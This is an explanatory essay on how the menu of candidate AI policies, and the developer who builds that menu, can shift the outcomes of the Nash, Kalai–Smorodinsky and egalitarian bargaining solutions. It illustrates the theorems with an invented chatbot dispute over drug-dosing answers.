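# How the Choice of Candidate AI Behaviors Steers Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and Egalitarian Bargaining Outcomes

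## What is being bargained over, and by what rules?

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that deals with parties who could all gain from an agreement but disagree about which one to make. The mathematician John Nash gave it its modern form in 1950, when he represented the problem as a set of numbers and proposed a rule for choosing among them. Nash had in mind trade between two nations, or an employer negotiating with a union. AI researchers now borrow the theory because the people who use an AI model want different things from it. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes methods that use a welfare or bargaining formula to combine the utilities of groups with conflicting values. According to the survey, how these methods behave depends strongly on the formula.

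The result also depends on the list of behaviors the developer applies the formula to. Economists proved the relevant theorems for abstract sets of options, and no published study appears to apply them directly to lists of AI behaviors. The applications to AI below are therefore inferences from the theorems and use invented numbers.

Suppose two groups disagree about how a chatbot should handle questions about recreational drugs. Harm-reduction workers (Group 1) want frank answers, including doses. A parents' association (Group 2) wants the model to refuse and refer the user to a doctor. The developer has promised to settle the matter by a fixed rule. It lists a few candidate policies, each a complete way the model could behave. It then asks each group how much it values each policy and applies the rule to the answers. The list is called the menu, and whoever decides what goes on it, usually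 the developer, is the menu-maker.

### From policies to points

A group's utility for a policy is a number that measures how much the group values it. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) uses a kind of utility that also covers gambles, so a coin toss between two outcomes is worth the average of their utilities. These utilities have no natural zero or unit, so multiplying them all by a positive number and adding a constant gives a scale that represents the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. Giving a whole group a single scale is a further idealization, since the members of a parents' association, for example, disagree among themselves.

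Once both groups have valued a policy, it can be plotted on a graph with Group 1's utility on one axis and Group 2's on the other. The feasible set contains every pair of utilities the groups can reach from the menu. The disagreement point gives the utilities they get if they reach no agreement. For the chatbot, no agreement might mean that the present model stays in service or that the developer releases nothing. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that an agreement needs everyone's consent, so any one party can cause disagreement by refusing.

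The ideal point lists the highest utility each group could get among feasible outcomes that no group finds worse than disagreement. It is usually infeasible because the groups rarely share a favorite policy. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other feasible outcome makes some group better off without making another worse off. Bargaining theorists also use a weaker test, which an outcome passes if no other feasible outcome makes every group better off.

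Nash assumed that the parties could agree on lotteries as well as single outcomes. A developer could, for example, draw the chatbot's policy at random before release, with odds the groups had accepted. The utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its parts, so the lotteries between two policies fill in the straight line between their points. The points for all the lotteries over a menu form a convex set, a shape without dents or holes. Nash used convexity in his proof to guarantee that a single point wins. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), which recasts the pooling of preferences as bargaining over lotteries, treats convexity as a requirement of both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

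Other theorists do without convexity. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, admits non-convex sets to cover situations where randomizing is invalid or prohibited. Nagahisa and Tanaka (2002), in *Kalai-Smorodinsky解の公理化* (an axiomatization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution), go further and allow finite lists of options, which they call a very realistic assumption. They observe that convexity requires both that each party values a gamble at its expected utility and that a randomizing device is available. Accepting a finite list in effect denies one of these conditions, and they think it is the randomizing device. A menu of AI policies is a finite list unless the developer agrees to randomize.

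The other standard assumption is free disposal, which means that the parties can lower any group's utility without affecting the others. Kıbrıs assumes it only for utilities above the disagreement point. In the chatbot case, the developer would need a way to make the model slightly worse for one group without affecting the other, perhaps by slowing its answers to the first group's members. Nobody would ask for this, but theorists assume it is possible because it fills in the area below the best outcomes. Without it, one of the three rules can fail to give a sensible point.

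After this translation, the solution depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point, so two disputes that share both have the same solution, however different they are otherwise. Kıbrıs notes that this property, called welfarism, has drawn criticism. Under welfarism, a menu-maker cannot change the outcome by rewording a policy unless the new wording changes how a group values it. Adding or removing a feasible point can change the outcome even if every group values every policy as before.

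### Three solutions

The two groups' utilities are u₁ and u₂ at a given outcome and d₁ and d₂ at disagreement, and the entries of the ideal point are a₁ and a₂. A group's gain is u − d, and its greatest possible gain is a − d. All three rules are restricted to outcomes that leave neither group worse off than disagreement.

The Nash solution is the outcome with the largest product of gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

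With more than two groups, the product has one factor for each group. The formula is the same for a convex set and a finite menu. *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite* (Mariotti, 1998) derives the solution from axioms for collections of problems that include finite ones or consist entirely of them. Under this notion of fairness, a small shift is worth making if it raises one group's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's.

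Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced part of Nash's list of axioms and arrived at a different rule, which measures each gain against the most that the group could have hoped for:

(u₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) and (u₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂)

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a fair outcome gives every group the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. On a convex set with two groups, the solution is the best such outcome, which lies where a straight line from the disagreement point towards the ideal point meets the edge of the feasible set. On a finite menu the line will usually miss every option, so the rule selects the option whose smallest fraction is largest. Nakamura confirms that this version gives the same answer as the original on convex sets. In machine learning, *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies the rule to training a predictor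 that has to serve several groups, measuring each group's improvement against the best it could have had.

The egalitarian solution, which Kıbrıs traces to Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, drops the division and looks at the gains themselves:

u₁ − d₁ and u₂ − d₂

Under the egalitarian solution, fairness means that everybody gains the same amount. On a convex set with free disposal, the solution is the best outcome at which all gains are equal. On a finite menu, it is the option whose smallest gain is largest.

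The egalitarian rule is the one that needs free disposal. Suppose the only policy gives Group 1 a payoff of 8 and Group 2 a payoff of 4, disagreement gives both groups 0, and the groups may use lotteries between the two. The feasible set is then a straight line from (0,0) to (8,4), and the only point on it with equal gains is (0,0), where neither group gains. Free disposal adds the point (4,4), which becomes the egalitarian solution. Group 1 gives up half its gain without increasing Group 2's. Because of cases like this, Kıbrıs credits the rule with only weak Pareto efficiency. The finite version avoids this waste because it has to choose an actual policy from the menu.

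Finite menus can produce ties. Nagahisa and Tanaka therefore let the solution be a set of options, but the set may include dominated options, which are worse for one group and no better for any other. For example, under Kalai–Smorodinsky, a policy that gives both groups half of their greatest possible gain ties with one that gives the first group half and the second nine-tenths, because the smallest fraction is one-half in both. Nagahisa and Tanaka prove that no solution can satisfy their five axioms and always avoid dominated options. *Maximin Relative Improvement* also notes that with more than two groups, the rule may produce several solutions or a dominated one. A developer would need to settle a tie-breaking procedure before anyone knows which options will tie. Otherwise, whoever breaks the ties gains another way to steer the result.

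The three rules can select different outcomes in the same negotiation. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. The Union's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is the square root of t, which makes the candidate risk-averse. The Nash solution is a tariff of one-third, with utilities of about 0.67 for the Union and 0.58 for the candidate. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions are both a tariff of about 0.38, which gives each side about 0.62. According to *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026), the Nash solution tends to react more strongly to one party's bargaining advantage, while Kalai–Smorodinsky reflects the idea that two parties who could each have had everything deserve equal shares. The paper also notes some experimental evidence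 that people prefer something closer to Kalai–Smorodinsky.

### A menu of three policies

Suppose that in the chatbot dispute, disagreement is worth (0,0) and the menu holds three policies. Under P, the model gives frank answers, including doses, for utilities of (8,4) to Groups 1 and 2. Under Q, it gives safety information but no doses, for (6,6). Under R, it refuses and refers the user to a doctor, for (4,8). Each group's best policy gives it a utility of 8, so the ideal point is (8,8).

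| Policy | Utilities | Product of gains (Nash) | Fractions of greatest gain | Smallest fraction (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | Smallest gain (egalitarian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (8,4) | 32 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Q | (6,6) | **36** | 0.75 and 0.75 | **0.75** | **6** |
| R | (4,8) | 32 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 4 |

All three rules pick Q, even when lotteries are allowed. The three points lie on a straight line where the utilities add up to 12, so mixing the policies produces nothing above that line. Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so the Nash solution is (6,6). The ideal point is still (8,8), and the line to it from (0,0) meets the edge of the set at (6,6), which is therefore the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. It is also the egalitarian solution because it is the best point with equal gains. A fair coin toss between P and R would give the same expected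 utilities as Q.

The rules agree partly because of the units used to measure utility. Suppose Group 1 had reported utilities twice as large, with no change in what it wants. The policies become P = (16,4), Q = (12,6) and R = (8,8). The Nash products double to 64, 72 and 64, so Q still wins. The Kalai–Smorodinsky fractions don't change, because Group 1's greatest possible gain doubles along with its gains. But the smallest gains are now 4, 6 and 8, so the egalitarian solution moves to R, the worst of the three policies for Group 1.

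Changing the units of utility does not affect the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes, but it can change the egalitarian one. Kıbrıs also shows this with the tariff example. When both sides have linear utilities, all three rules set the tariff at one-half. Doubling the Union's utility raises the egalitarian tariff to two-thirds but leaves the other two unchanged. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) wrongly lists Kalai–Smorodinsky as sensitive to scale, when insensitivity to scale is one of the four axioms from which Kalai and Smorodinsky derived the rule.

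Anyone who uses the egalitarian solution must therefore be able to say that one unit of gain for the harm-reduction workers matters as much as one unit for the parents. Kalai acknowledges this requirement in his subtitle, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Nash made no such comparison. In his example of two people bartering household goods, the solution gives one a gain of 12 and the other a gain of 5, but this doesn't mean the first did better, because Nash regarded the two scales as arbitrary. Comparing utilities is a practical difficulty for AI developers as well as a philosophical one, because if the groups' utilities come from ratings, somebody has to decide how to convert one group's ratings into another's, and under the egalitarian rule that decision can determine the outcome.

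### What the menu-maker can do

Even when the rule and the groups' preferences are fixed, the menu-maker can still try to steer the outcome in several ways. It can add a policy, even one it expects to lose, or delete one. It can stage the choice, so that the groups first choose among some of the policies and the winner faces new ones in a later round. It can allow or forbid lotteries between policies. It can also set the disagreement point by deciding what happens to the model if the groups fail to agree. Garrido-Merchán, who treats the three solutions as ways of combining several agents' returns in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), says that the designer has to specify this fallback but usually leaves it implicit.

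In the extreme case, deletion leaves only one policy on the menu, such as P or R. Any rule that must choose from the menu then chooses that policy, whatever formula the rule uses.

The groups' one remaining defense is to refuse an offer. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a language model play the representatives of three groups. One representative requested a plan, another chose the only offer, and all three voted on it. If anyone voted no, every group received a fallback payoff. Across 60 games, each with two versions of the proposer, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone. The other 83 offers would each have reduced one group's points, and that group's representative vetoed every one. In an earlier set of games with a different model, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority voting, all at one group's expense, while only two passed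 when unanimity was required, both of which helped everyone.

A veto of this kind protects a group only from ending up below its fallback. Group 2 gets 4 from P and would get 6 from Q, but if P is the only policy on the menu, refusing it leaves Group 2 with 0. No bargaining rule can prevent this if the menu-maker is unconstrained. The choice of rule starts to matter when the menu-maker must, for example, list every policy that a group submits or keep a policy on the menu once the groups have seen it. The rules then block different moves, because adding or removing a policy may shift the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution even when it leaves the Nash solution unchanged.

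## What does independence of irrelevant alternatives protect under the Nash solution?

Nash listed the conditions he thought a solution should meet and proved that only maximizing the product of gains meets them all. One condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, concerns what happens when some of the options disappear. It blocks several of the menu-maker's moves but not others.

### Nash's condition

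Write c(S) for the solution that a rule selects from a feasible set S, and hold the disagreement point fixed. The condition is:

If T contains S, and c(T) lies in S, then c(S) = c(T).

Suppose the groups in the chatbot dispute would settle on Q, the policy of giving safety information without doses, from a long list of policies. If some of the others are removed and Q remains, the groups should still settle on Q. Nash numbered this condition but did not name it, and later economists called it independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Kıbrıs uses the more neutral term "contraction independence" and notes that economists dispute whether the removed options are irrelevant.

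Nash argues for the condition as follows. If two rational people regard c(T) as a fair bargain, and S contains c(T), they should also accept an agreement "of lesser restrictiveness" to pursue nothing outside S. After that agreement, they can bargain only over S, and c(T) is still the fair bargain.

Nash also required that no feasible outcome be better for both parties than the solution. If the feasible set is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two parties' utilities leaves it unchanged, the solution must give both the same utility. Finally, changing the units of either party's utility must not change which outcome is chosen.

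### How the proof works

Suppose the chatbot menu contains only P (8,4) and Q (6,6), disagreement is worth (0,0), and the developer allows lotteries and free disposal. Q has the largest product of gains, 36. Nash has to show that any rule meeting his conditions must choose Q. The symmetry condition doesn't apply directly, because P favors Group 1 and the menu has no matching policy that favors Group 2. The proof solves this problem in four steps.

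1. Divide each group's utilities by what the group gets at the point with the largest product. Here both divisors are 6, so Q moves to (1,1) and P to about (1.33, 0.67). Since units don't matter, this cannot change which policy wins.

2. Show that the rescaled set contains no point where the utilities add up to more than 2. If it contained (2, 0.5), for example, a coin toss between that point and (1,1) would be worth (1.5, 0.75), with a product of 1.125. But the largest product is 1, so (2, 0.5) cannot be in the set. The same argument excludes every other point above the line, though the lottery may have to give (1,1) better odds.

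3. Enclose the set in a larger, symmetric one whose edge lies along the line where utilities add up to 2. Nash drew a square, but a triangle with corners at (0,0), (2,0) and (0,2) is enough here. By symmetry, the solution of the triangle gives both groups the same utility, and by efficiency it lies on the edge, so it must be (1,1).

4. Delete everything in the triangle that was not in the original set. The point (1,1) survives, so by IIA it is also the solution of the original set. Undoing the rescaling gives Q.

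The proof uses IIA only in the last step. Without it, the other conditions would settle only disputes that a change of units can make symmetric. In the original units, the triangle includes R (4,8), the refusal policy that Group 2 prefers. The proof in effect adds R and more extreme policies to the menu, finds the winner, and then removes them.

*A New Insight into Three Bargaining Solutions in Convex Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2004) gives a different proof, which uses IIA twice to reach a contradiction. In the chatbot example, suppose a rule meets all of Nash's conditions but picks P from some menu that also offers Q. By IIA, the rule must still pick P when the menu is cut to P and Q. But adding R to P and Q makes the set symmetric, so the rule must pick Q from those three, and by IIA it must still pick Q when R is removed. The rule would then have to pick both P and Q from the same two-policy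 menu.

IIA makes one of Nash's other conditions, efficiency, unnecessary. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with the requirement that both parties gain something. Suppose a rule chose (3,3) when (6,6) was available. Halving everyone's utilities produces a set that lies inside the old one and still contains (3,3), so by IIA (3,3) remains the solution. But halving the utilities only changes the units, so the solution should become (1.5, 1.5). A rule that satisfies both conditions therefore cannot choose a wasteful outcome.

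### Two consequences for menus

Nash proved his theorem for convex sets, but the Nash solution also satisfies IIA on a finite menu. A policy's product of gains depends only on its own utilities and the disagreement point, so adding or removing other policies doesn't change it. This has two consequences for the menu-maker, although Nash did not put them in these terms.

Deleting losing policies doesn't change which policy the Nash solution selects. If the developer removes R from the menu of P, Q and R, P still scores 32 and Q still scores 36, so Q still wins. If the developer also removes P, Q is the only policy left.

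If adding policies changes the outcome, the new winner must be one of the added policies. Let S be the old menu and T the new one. If the winner on T were already in S, then by IIA it would also have won on S, and the outcome would not have changed. A menu-maker therefore cannot make P win by adding a decoy, that is, another policy that loses.

Suppose the developer adds policy D, under which the model volunteers doses and drops all its warnings, for utilities of (10,1). D's Nash product is 10, so Q still wins with 36. D raises Group 1's maximum utility from 8 to 10, which can change the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, but the Nash product doesn't depend on that maximum.

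Both consequences assume that the groups' utilities and the disagreement point stay the same. If the developer allows lotteries over policies, the winner may be one of them, and deleting any policy in that lottery also deletes the winner.

### What the menu-maker can still do

The table shows how several changes to the original menu affect the Nash outcome when the developer does not allow lotteries.

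| Change to the menu | Products of gains | Nash outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | P 32, Q 36, R 32 | Q |
| Delete R | P 32, Q 36 | Q |
| Add D (10,1) | P 32, Q 36, R 32, D 10 | Q |
| Delete Q | P 32, R 32 | P and R tie |
| Delete Q and R | P 32 | P |
| Add F (13,3) | P 32, Q 36, R 32, F 39 | F |

IIA offers no protection once the winner is removed. Deleting Q leaves frank answers and refusal tied at 32, and whoever breaks the tie decides between them. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) states IIA for rules that can return several winners. If any of the old winners remain on the smaller menu, those that remain are its only winners. He points out that such a rule does not specify how to break ties.

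A tie-breaking procedure can also let decoys affect the outcome. Suppose the developer breaks ties by choosing the tied policy closest to the average of the menu. With only P and R listed, the average is (6,6), which is equally close to both. Adding D moves the average to about (7.3, 4.3), which is much closer to P, so P wins because D was listed, even though D itself loses. If the developer instead ranks all conceivable policies in advance and uses that ranking only for ties, losing policies have no influence.

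A small improvement can also break a tie. If the developer refines P so that it is worth (8.2, 4.1), its product rises to about 33.6 and R no longer wins. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, object to this kind of result. In their example, a fair option and an option with higher total utility both win because neither is clearly better. A new option is then added that is better for everybody than the fair one. They think it natural to choose the new option and the high-total one, and drop the old fair one. The set-valued form of IIA rules this out, because if one old winner still wins after an option is added, the others must too. Their alternative solutions return larger sets of winners than a Nash-type product does, which would leave more decisions to whoever breaks the ties.

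The menu-maker's most powerful remaining move is to find a new policy that wins outright. F might be a version of the chatbot designed closely around the needs of harm-reduction workers. Its Nash product is 39, compared with 36 for Q, although Group 2's gain falls from 6 to 3. Xu and Yoshihara's expansion independence condition would prevent this by requiring the old winner to keep its place after an expansion as long as it is still efficient. Q is still efficient after F is added, since F is worse for Group 2. The egalitarian solution satisfies expansion independence, but Xu and Yoshihara show that the Nash solution does not.

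The Nash formula also doesn't guarantee Group 2 any minimum gain above the disagreement point. To beat Q, a policy that gives Group 2 a gain of g must give Group 1 more than 36/g. A policy that gives Group 2 a gain of only 1 would beat Q if it gave Group 1 a gain of 37. Whether such a policy exists depends on what the model can do and what Group 1 wants. A developer can therefore shift the outcome without a decoy by searching harder for policies that please one group than for policies that please the other.

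### Other conditions with the same name

A developer who says its rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives might mean something quite different from Nash's condition. The best-known condition of that name is from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who used it to prove that no method of combining individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable demands. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, by Peitler and Schlag, separates Arrow's condition from another assumption that often goes unstated.

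Arrow's IIA concerns changes in preferences about options that are not on the menu. If the parents' association changes its mind about a policy that the developer never listed, this must not affect how society ranks P, Q and R. Nash's condition instead concerns changes to the menu while preferences stay the same.

Peitler and Schlag illustrate a drawback of Arrow's condition with a case about five kindergarten children, taken from Pearce. Four of them prefer option x to option y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys and y only 1,000. The fifth is fatally ill and will be cured only under y. Considering unavailable options in which one of the other children dies would show how little the extra toy matters by comparison, but Arrow's condition excludes that information.

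The unstated assumption, menu independence, is that removing options must not change how society ranks those that remain. Peitler and Schlag also question this, using an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest may prefer taking nothing to taking the last apple in a bowl, but prefer taking that same apple if there is another one beside it.

A rule that always picks the top option in a menu-independent ranking satisfies Nash's IIA, because that option stays on top when others are removed. Arrow's IIA does not guarantee that the chosen option stays chosen when others are removed.

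A bargaining rule that Peitler and Schlag propose shows the difference. Like Kalai–Smorodinsky, it expresses each group's gain as a fraction of its greatest possible gain, but it then adds the fractions. On the original menu, P, Q and R all total 1.5. After the developer adds D (10,1), Group 1's greatest possible gain is 10, and the totals become 1.3 for P, 1.35 for Q, 1.4 for R and 1.125 for D. Adding D, which comes last, makes R the sole winner. The rule satisfies Arrow's condition because it uses no information about options off the menu, but a decoy can still change its outcome.

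In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the same name to another condition, about choices that vary by chance. Suppose somebody faced with P and R chooses P twice as often as R. Under Luce's condition, adding Q may make both choices less frequent, but the ratio between their probabilities must stay the same, so the person still chooses P twice as often as R. Nash's condition fixes which policy wins, and his solution does not assign each policy a probability of winning.

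Arrow also formulated a "choice axiom" in 1959 that does concern changes to the menu. Lahiri (1995), in *A Comment on Nashs Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives Assumption for Choice Problems*, observes that this axiom is formally equivalent to Nash's IIA when a rule always picks a single option. Salles (2023), in *The possibility of generalized social choice functions*, extends the social choice framework to handle Nash's condition.

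### Should deleted options count?

Critics of Nash's condition argue that an option can matter even if nobody expects to choose it. According to Kıbrıs, this controversy motivated Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. Nakada and Nakamura quote the economist William Thomson's version of the objection, which asks why the compromise should not move against a party that bears most of the loss of options.

Suppose P is removed from the original menu in the chatbot case. Q is still the Nash solution. Before the removal, each group accepted 6 when its favorite policy would have given it 8. Afterwards, Q is Group 1's favorite among the remaining policies, so Group 1 concedes nothing while Group 2 still gives up 2. A critic would say that the outcome should move towards Group 2, because Group 1 can no longer claim the 8 it would have received under P.

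Nakamura makes the same point in terms of bargaining power, arguing that deletions can shift it even though the outcome stays the same under IIA. He proposes a weaker condition that applies only when the parties' maximum utilities are equal to each other both before and after the deletion. In the example, these maximums are 8 and 8 before P is deleted and 6 and 8 afterwards, so his condition doesn't apply and the outcome could change.

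The objection matters more if the rule is meant to be fair than if it is meant to predict what bargainers will do. *Fair Bargains* accepts that IIA may be a sensible test of an individual's rationality but doubts that it is a compelling requirement of fair arbitration. It cites the game theorist Ken Binmore, who thinks people misunderstand Nash when they read his axioms as standards for an arbitrator. A developer that applies the Nash solution to groups of users is treating the axioms as such standards.

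The main reply is that a rule that violates IIA does not compare outcomes consistently. In *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, Peters and Wakker (1991) studied rules that select a single outcome from every compact convex set of positive utilities. They showed that such a rule satisfies IIA if and only if its choices maximize some relation of the form "x is at least as good as y". They suggest that this explains Nash's phrase about lesser restrictiveness, since the parties have to agree on fewer comparisons when the set is smaller.

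That relation need not be a proper ranking, because it can contain cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. For two parties, Peters and Wakker prove that if the rule is also efficient and continuous (small changes in the set produce only small changes in the outcome), IIA holds exactly when the rule maximizes a numerical score. With three or more parties, an efficient and continuous rule can satisfy IIA and still produce cycles, so they need a stronger condition, the strong axiom of revealed preference, which rules out cycles of any length. The Nash solution has no cycles for any number of parties because it ranks outcomes by a number, the product of gains.

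Arrow showed in 1959 that pairwise choices also cannot form a circle if the rule satisfies IIA and must pick one winner from every finite menu. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. One of them must win when all three are on the menu, and by IIA it must also beat each of the other two in pairs. This is a contradiction, because each option in the circle loses to one of the others.

Nakada and Nakamura allow ties and non-convex sets. They find that an efficient and continuous solution satisfies the set-valued form of IIA exactly when it picks the highest-ranked available outcomes under one complete ranking, which is the same for every menu. If the solution must also not depend on the units of utility, the ranking has to compare weighted products of gains. This is because taking logarithms turns a change of units into the addition of a constant, and a ranking unaffected by such additions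 must compare weighted sums of logarithms. Treating the groups alike makes the weights equal, which gives the Nash solution.

Peitler argues that even this is not full consistency. If an arbitrator has to give an indivisible item to one of two people, the Nash solution favors a coin toss over giving it to either person outright. An arbitrator who followed the standard theory of rational choice under risk could not strictly prefer the toss to both of its possible results.

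Nakamura concedes that the criticism of IIA fails if somebody has already specified a welfare function, a formula for how good each outcome is for the groups together. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the bargaining rule is for. Deleting a worse outcome gives no reason to change the answer if the rule should identify the best outcome by a fixed standard, but a deletion can be relevant if the rule should reflect each group's bargaining position.

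Peitler and Schlag recommend a menu-independent rule for policymakers, who often face a series of yes-or-no decisions and need them to be consistent over time. For bargaining, they recommend the menu-dependent rule described above, because they think fairness depends on what is attainable. They also warn that a planner allowed to tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

That warning applies to a developer that writes the menu. If a new law prohibited frank answers about doses, Group 1's weaker position would be a fact about the dispute, and critics of IIA could reasonably argue that the outcome should change. But if the developer left P off the list, it would have created the weaker position itself, and a rule that responded to that weakness would give the developer another way to steer the result.

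## How can an option nobody picks move the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome?

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides each group's gain by the gain it would get from its favorite available policy. A policy can therefore change the fractions for all the others without being chosen. If the developer adds a policy that Group 1 prefers to all the existing ones, Group 1's fraction falls under each of them, while deleting Group 2's favorite raises Group 2's fraction under the policies that remain.

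### Adding a decoy

Suppose the developer adds policy X to the chatbot menu of P (frank answers), Q (safety information without doses) and R (refusal). Under X, the chatbot gives dosing advice adjusted to each user's weight and tolerance. The harm-reduction workers value X at 16, and the parents value it at 1, barely better than no agreement. The developer does not allow lotteries over policies, which could make X part of the winning mix.

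| Policy | Utilities | Fractions without X | Smallest | Fractions with X | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (8,4) | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | **0.5** |
| Q | (6,6) | 0.75 and 0.75 | **0.75** | 0.375 and 0.75 | 0.375 |
| R | (4,8) | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 and 1 | 0.25 |
| X | (16,1) | – | – | 1 and 0.125 | 0.125 |

Adding X moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome from Q to P, even though X itself ranks last. Group 1's utility rises from 6 to 8 and Group 2's falls from 6 to 4. The Nash and egalitarian outcomes stay at Q because X has a Nash product of only 16 and a smallest gain of 1.

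P overtakes Q only when the decoy is worth more than 12 to Group 1. With policy D (10,1) in place of X, Q still wins, with a smallest fraction of 0.6 against 0.5 for P. If Group 2 still values the decoy at 1, the decoy itself wins once it is worth more than 64 to Group 1.

Group 1 therefore has a reason to exaggerate its rating of X. If X were really worth 10 to Group 1, rating it at 16 would change the outcome from Q to P. Doubling all its ratings would not change the outcome, because its fractions would stay the same.

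The ideal point depends only on outcomes that no group finds worse than disagreement, so a policy worth (16,−1) would not work as a decoy on this menu. Kıbrıs mentions a variant of the rule, due to Kalai and Rosenthal, that sets the ideal point using each group's maximum over all feasible outcomes. A developer using that variant could steer the result with policies that the other group would certainly veto.

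### Deleting a losing policy

Now suppose the developer allows lotteries and starts again from P, Q and R. The outcome is Q, at (6,6). The developer then deletes R, which reduces Group 2's best utility from 8 to 6 and moves the ideal point to (8,6).

The new solution must divide utility between the groups in the ratio 8 to 6. On the line between P and Q the utilities add up to 12, so Group 1 gets 12 × 8/14, or about 6.86, and Group 2 gets 12 × 6/14, or about 5.14. The developer reaches this point by drawing P with probability 3/7 and Q with probability 4/7. Group 2 gets less than before because its favorite policy was removed, even though that policy was not being chosen.

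The Nash and egalitarian solutions stay at (6,6), which is still the most equal point on the line.

Without lotteries, this deletion would not change the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome either, since Q would score 0.75 and P about 0.67. With a finite menu, the outcome can stay the same after a modest change in the ideal point, but when it moves, it jumps from one policy to another. For example, deleting X from the four-policy menu moves the outcome from P back to Q.

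### The theorem of 1975

Kalai and Smorodinsky were trying to correct what they saw as a fault in Nash's rule. According to Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, they objected that a party can end up with less even when its opportunities improve at every level of utility the other party might demand.

Suppose the developer in the chatbot case allows lotteries and adds a version of P with an age check, worth (8,5), to the original menu. For any Group 1 utility between 4 and 8, Group 2 can now get more than before. But the Nash solution moves from (6,6) to about (7.33, 5.5), so Group 2 ends up worse off. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both groups about 6.29.

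To rule out such losses, Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed individual monotonicity. If the feasible set grows and the other groups' best possible utilities stay the same, the remaining group must not lose. For two groups, write a₂(S) for Group 2's best utility in the set S and c₁(S) for what the rule gives Group 1. The condition is:

If T contains S, and a₂(T) = a₂(S), then c₁(T) ≥ c₁(S).

The same must hold with the groups swapped. Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that, for two parties and convex feasible sets, only their rule satisfies this condition together with efficiency, symmetry and insensitivity to the units of utility. Nash proved that only a different rule satisfies the same three conditions together with IIA, so no rule can satisfy all five.

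The proof in Kıbrıs works as follows for the menu of P and Q, with lotteries and free disposal.

1. Divide each group's utilities by its best, which is 8 for Group 1 and 6 for Group 2. The ideal point becomes (1,1), P becomes (1, 0.67) and Q becomes (0.75, 1). The Kalai–Smorodinsky point becomes about (0.86, 0.86).

2. Inside this set, draw a smaller one with corners at (0,0), (1,0), (0.86, 0.86) and (0,1). Free disposal makes all four corners feasible. The smaller set is symmetric, so by symmetry and efficiency its solution must be (0.86, 0.86).

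3. Put back the rest of the original set. Each group's best utility is still 1, so individual monotonicity applies to both groups, and neither may get less than 0.86.

4. In the full set, (0.86, 0.86) is efficient, so no other point gives both groups at least that much. It is therefore the solution, and undoing the rescaling gives (6.86, 5.14).

This proof adds options instead of deleting them as Nash's does. The ideal point stays fixed in the third step, so the theorem needs only a weaker condition, restricted monotonicity, as Roth points out in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*. Restricted monotonicity requires that no group lose when the feasible set grows and the ideal point stays the same.

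Roth also proves that with three or more groups, no rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and restricted monotonicity together. For three groups, the counterexample amounts to a small menu that allows lotteries between two policies, worth (0,1,1) and (1,0,1), with disagreement worth 0 to everyone. Every efficient lottery gives Group 3 its best utility, 1. The developer then adds a policy worth (1,1,0). Each group's best is still 1, but the menu is now symmetric, so an efficient and symmetric rule must give each group two-thirds. Group 3 therefore loses a third of its utility, which violates restricted monotonicity.

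Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extended the theorem to many groups by changing both the rule and the condition. Imai's rule maximizes the smallest fraction, then breaks ties by the second smallest, and so on. According to *Maximin Relative Improvement*, the modified condition protects a group only when an enlargement does not change which combinations of utilities the other groups can reach. It does not protect Group 3 in Roth's example, because the addition lets Groups 1 and 2 both get 1, which they could not do before.

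### Who can lose from a decoy

When the developer adds X to the chatbot menu, Group 2's best utility stays at 8, so individual monotonicity requires that Group 1 not lose. Group 1's best utility rises from 8 to 16, so the condition does not prevent Group 2 from losing, and Group 2's utility falls by 2. This helps a menu-maker who favors Group 1, because a decoy that raises only Group 1's best utility cannot make Group 1 worse off, though it may have no effect.

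The theorem covers only convex sets, but the guarantee also holds for decoys on a finite menu, apart from ties. A decoy that raises Group 1's best utility lowers Group 1's fraction under every older policy and doesn't change the other groups' fractions. If the old winner's smallest fraction stays the same, that policy still wins, because no other older policy's smallest fraction has risen. If the old winner's smallest fraction falls, that fraction is now Group 1's. Any older policy that beats the old winner must then give Group 1 a larger fraction, and so a higher utility.

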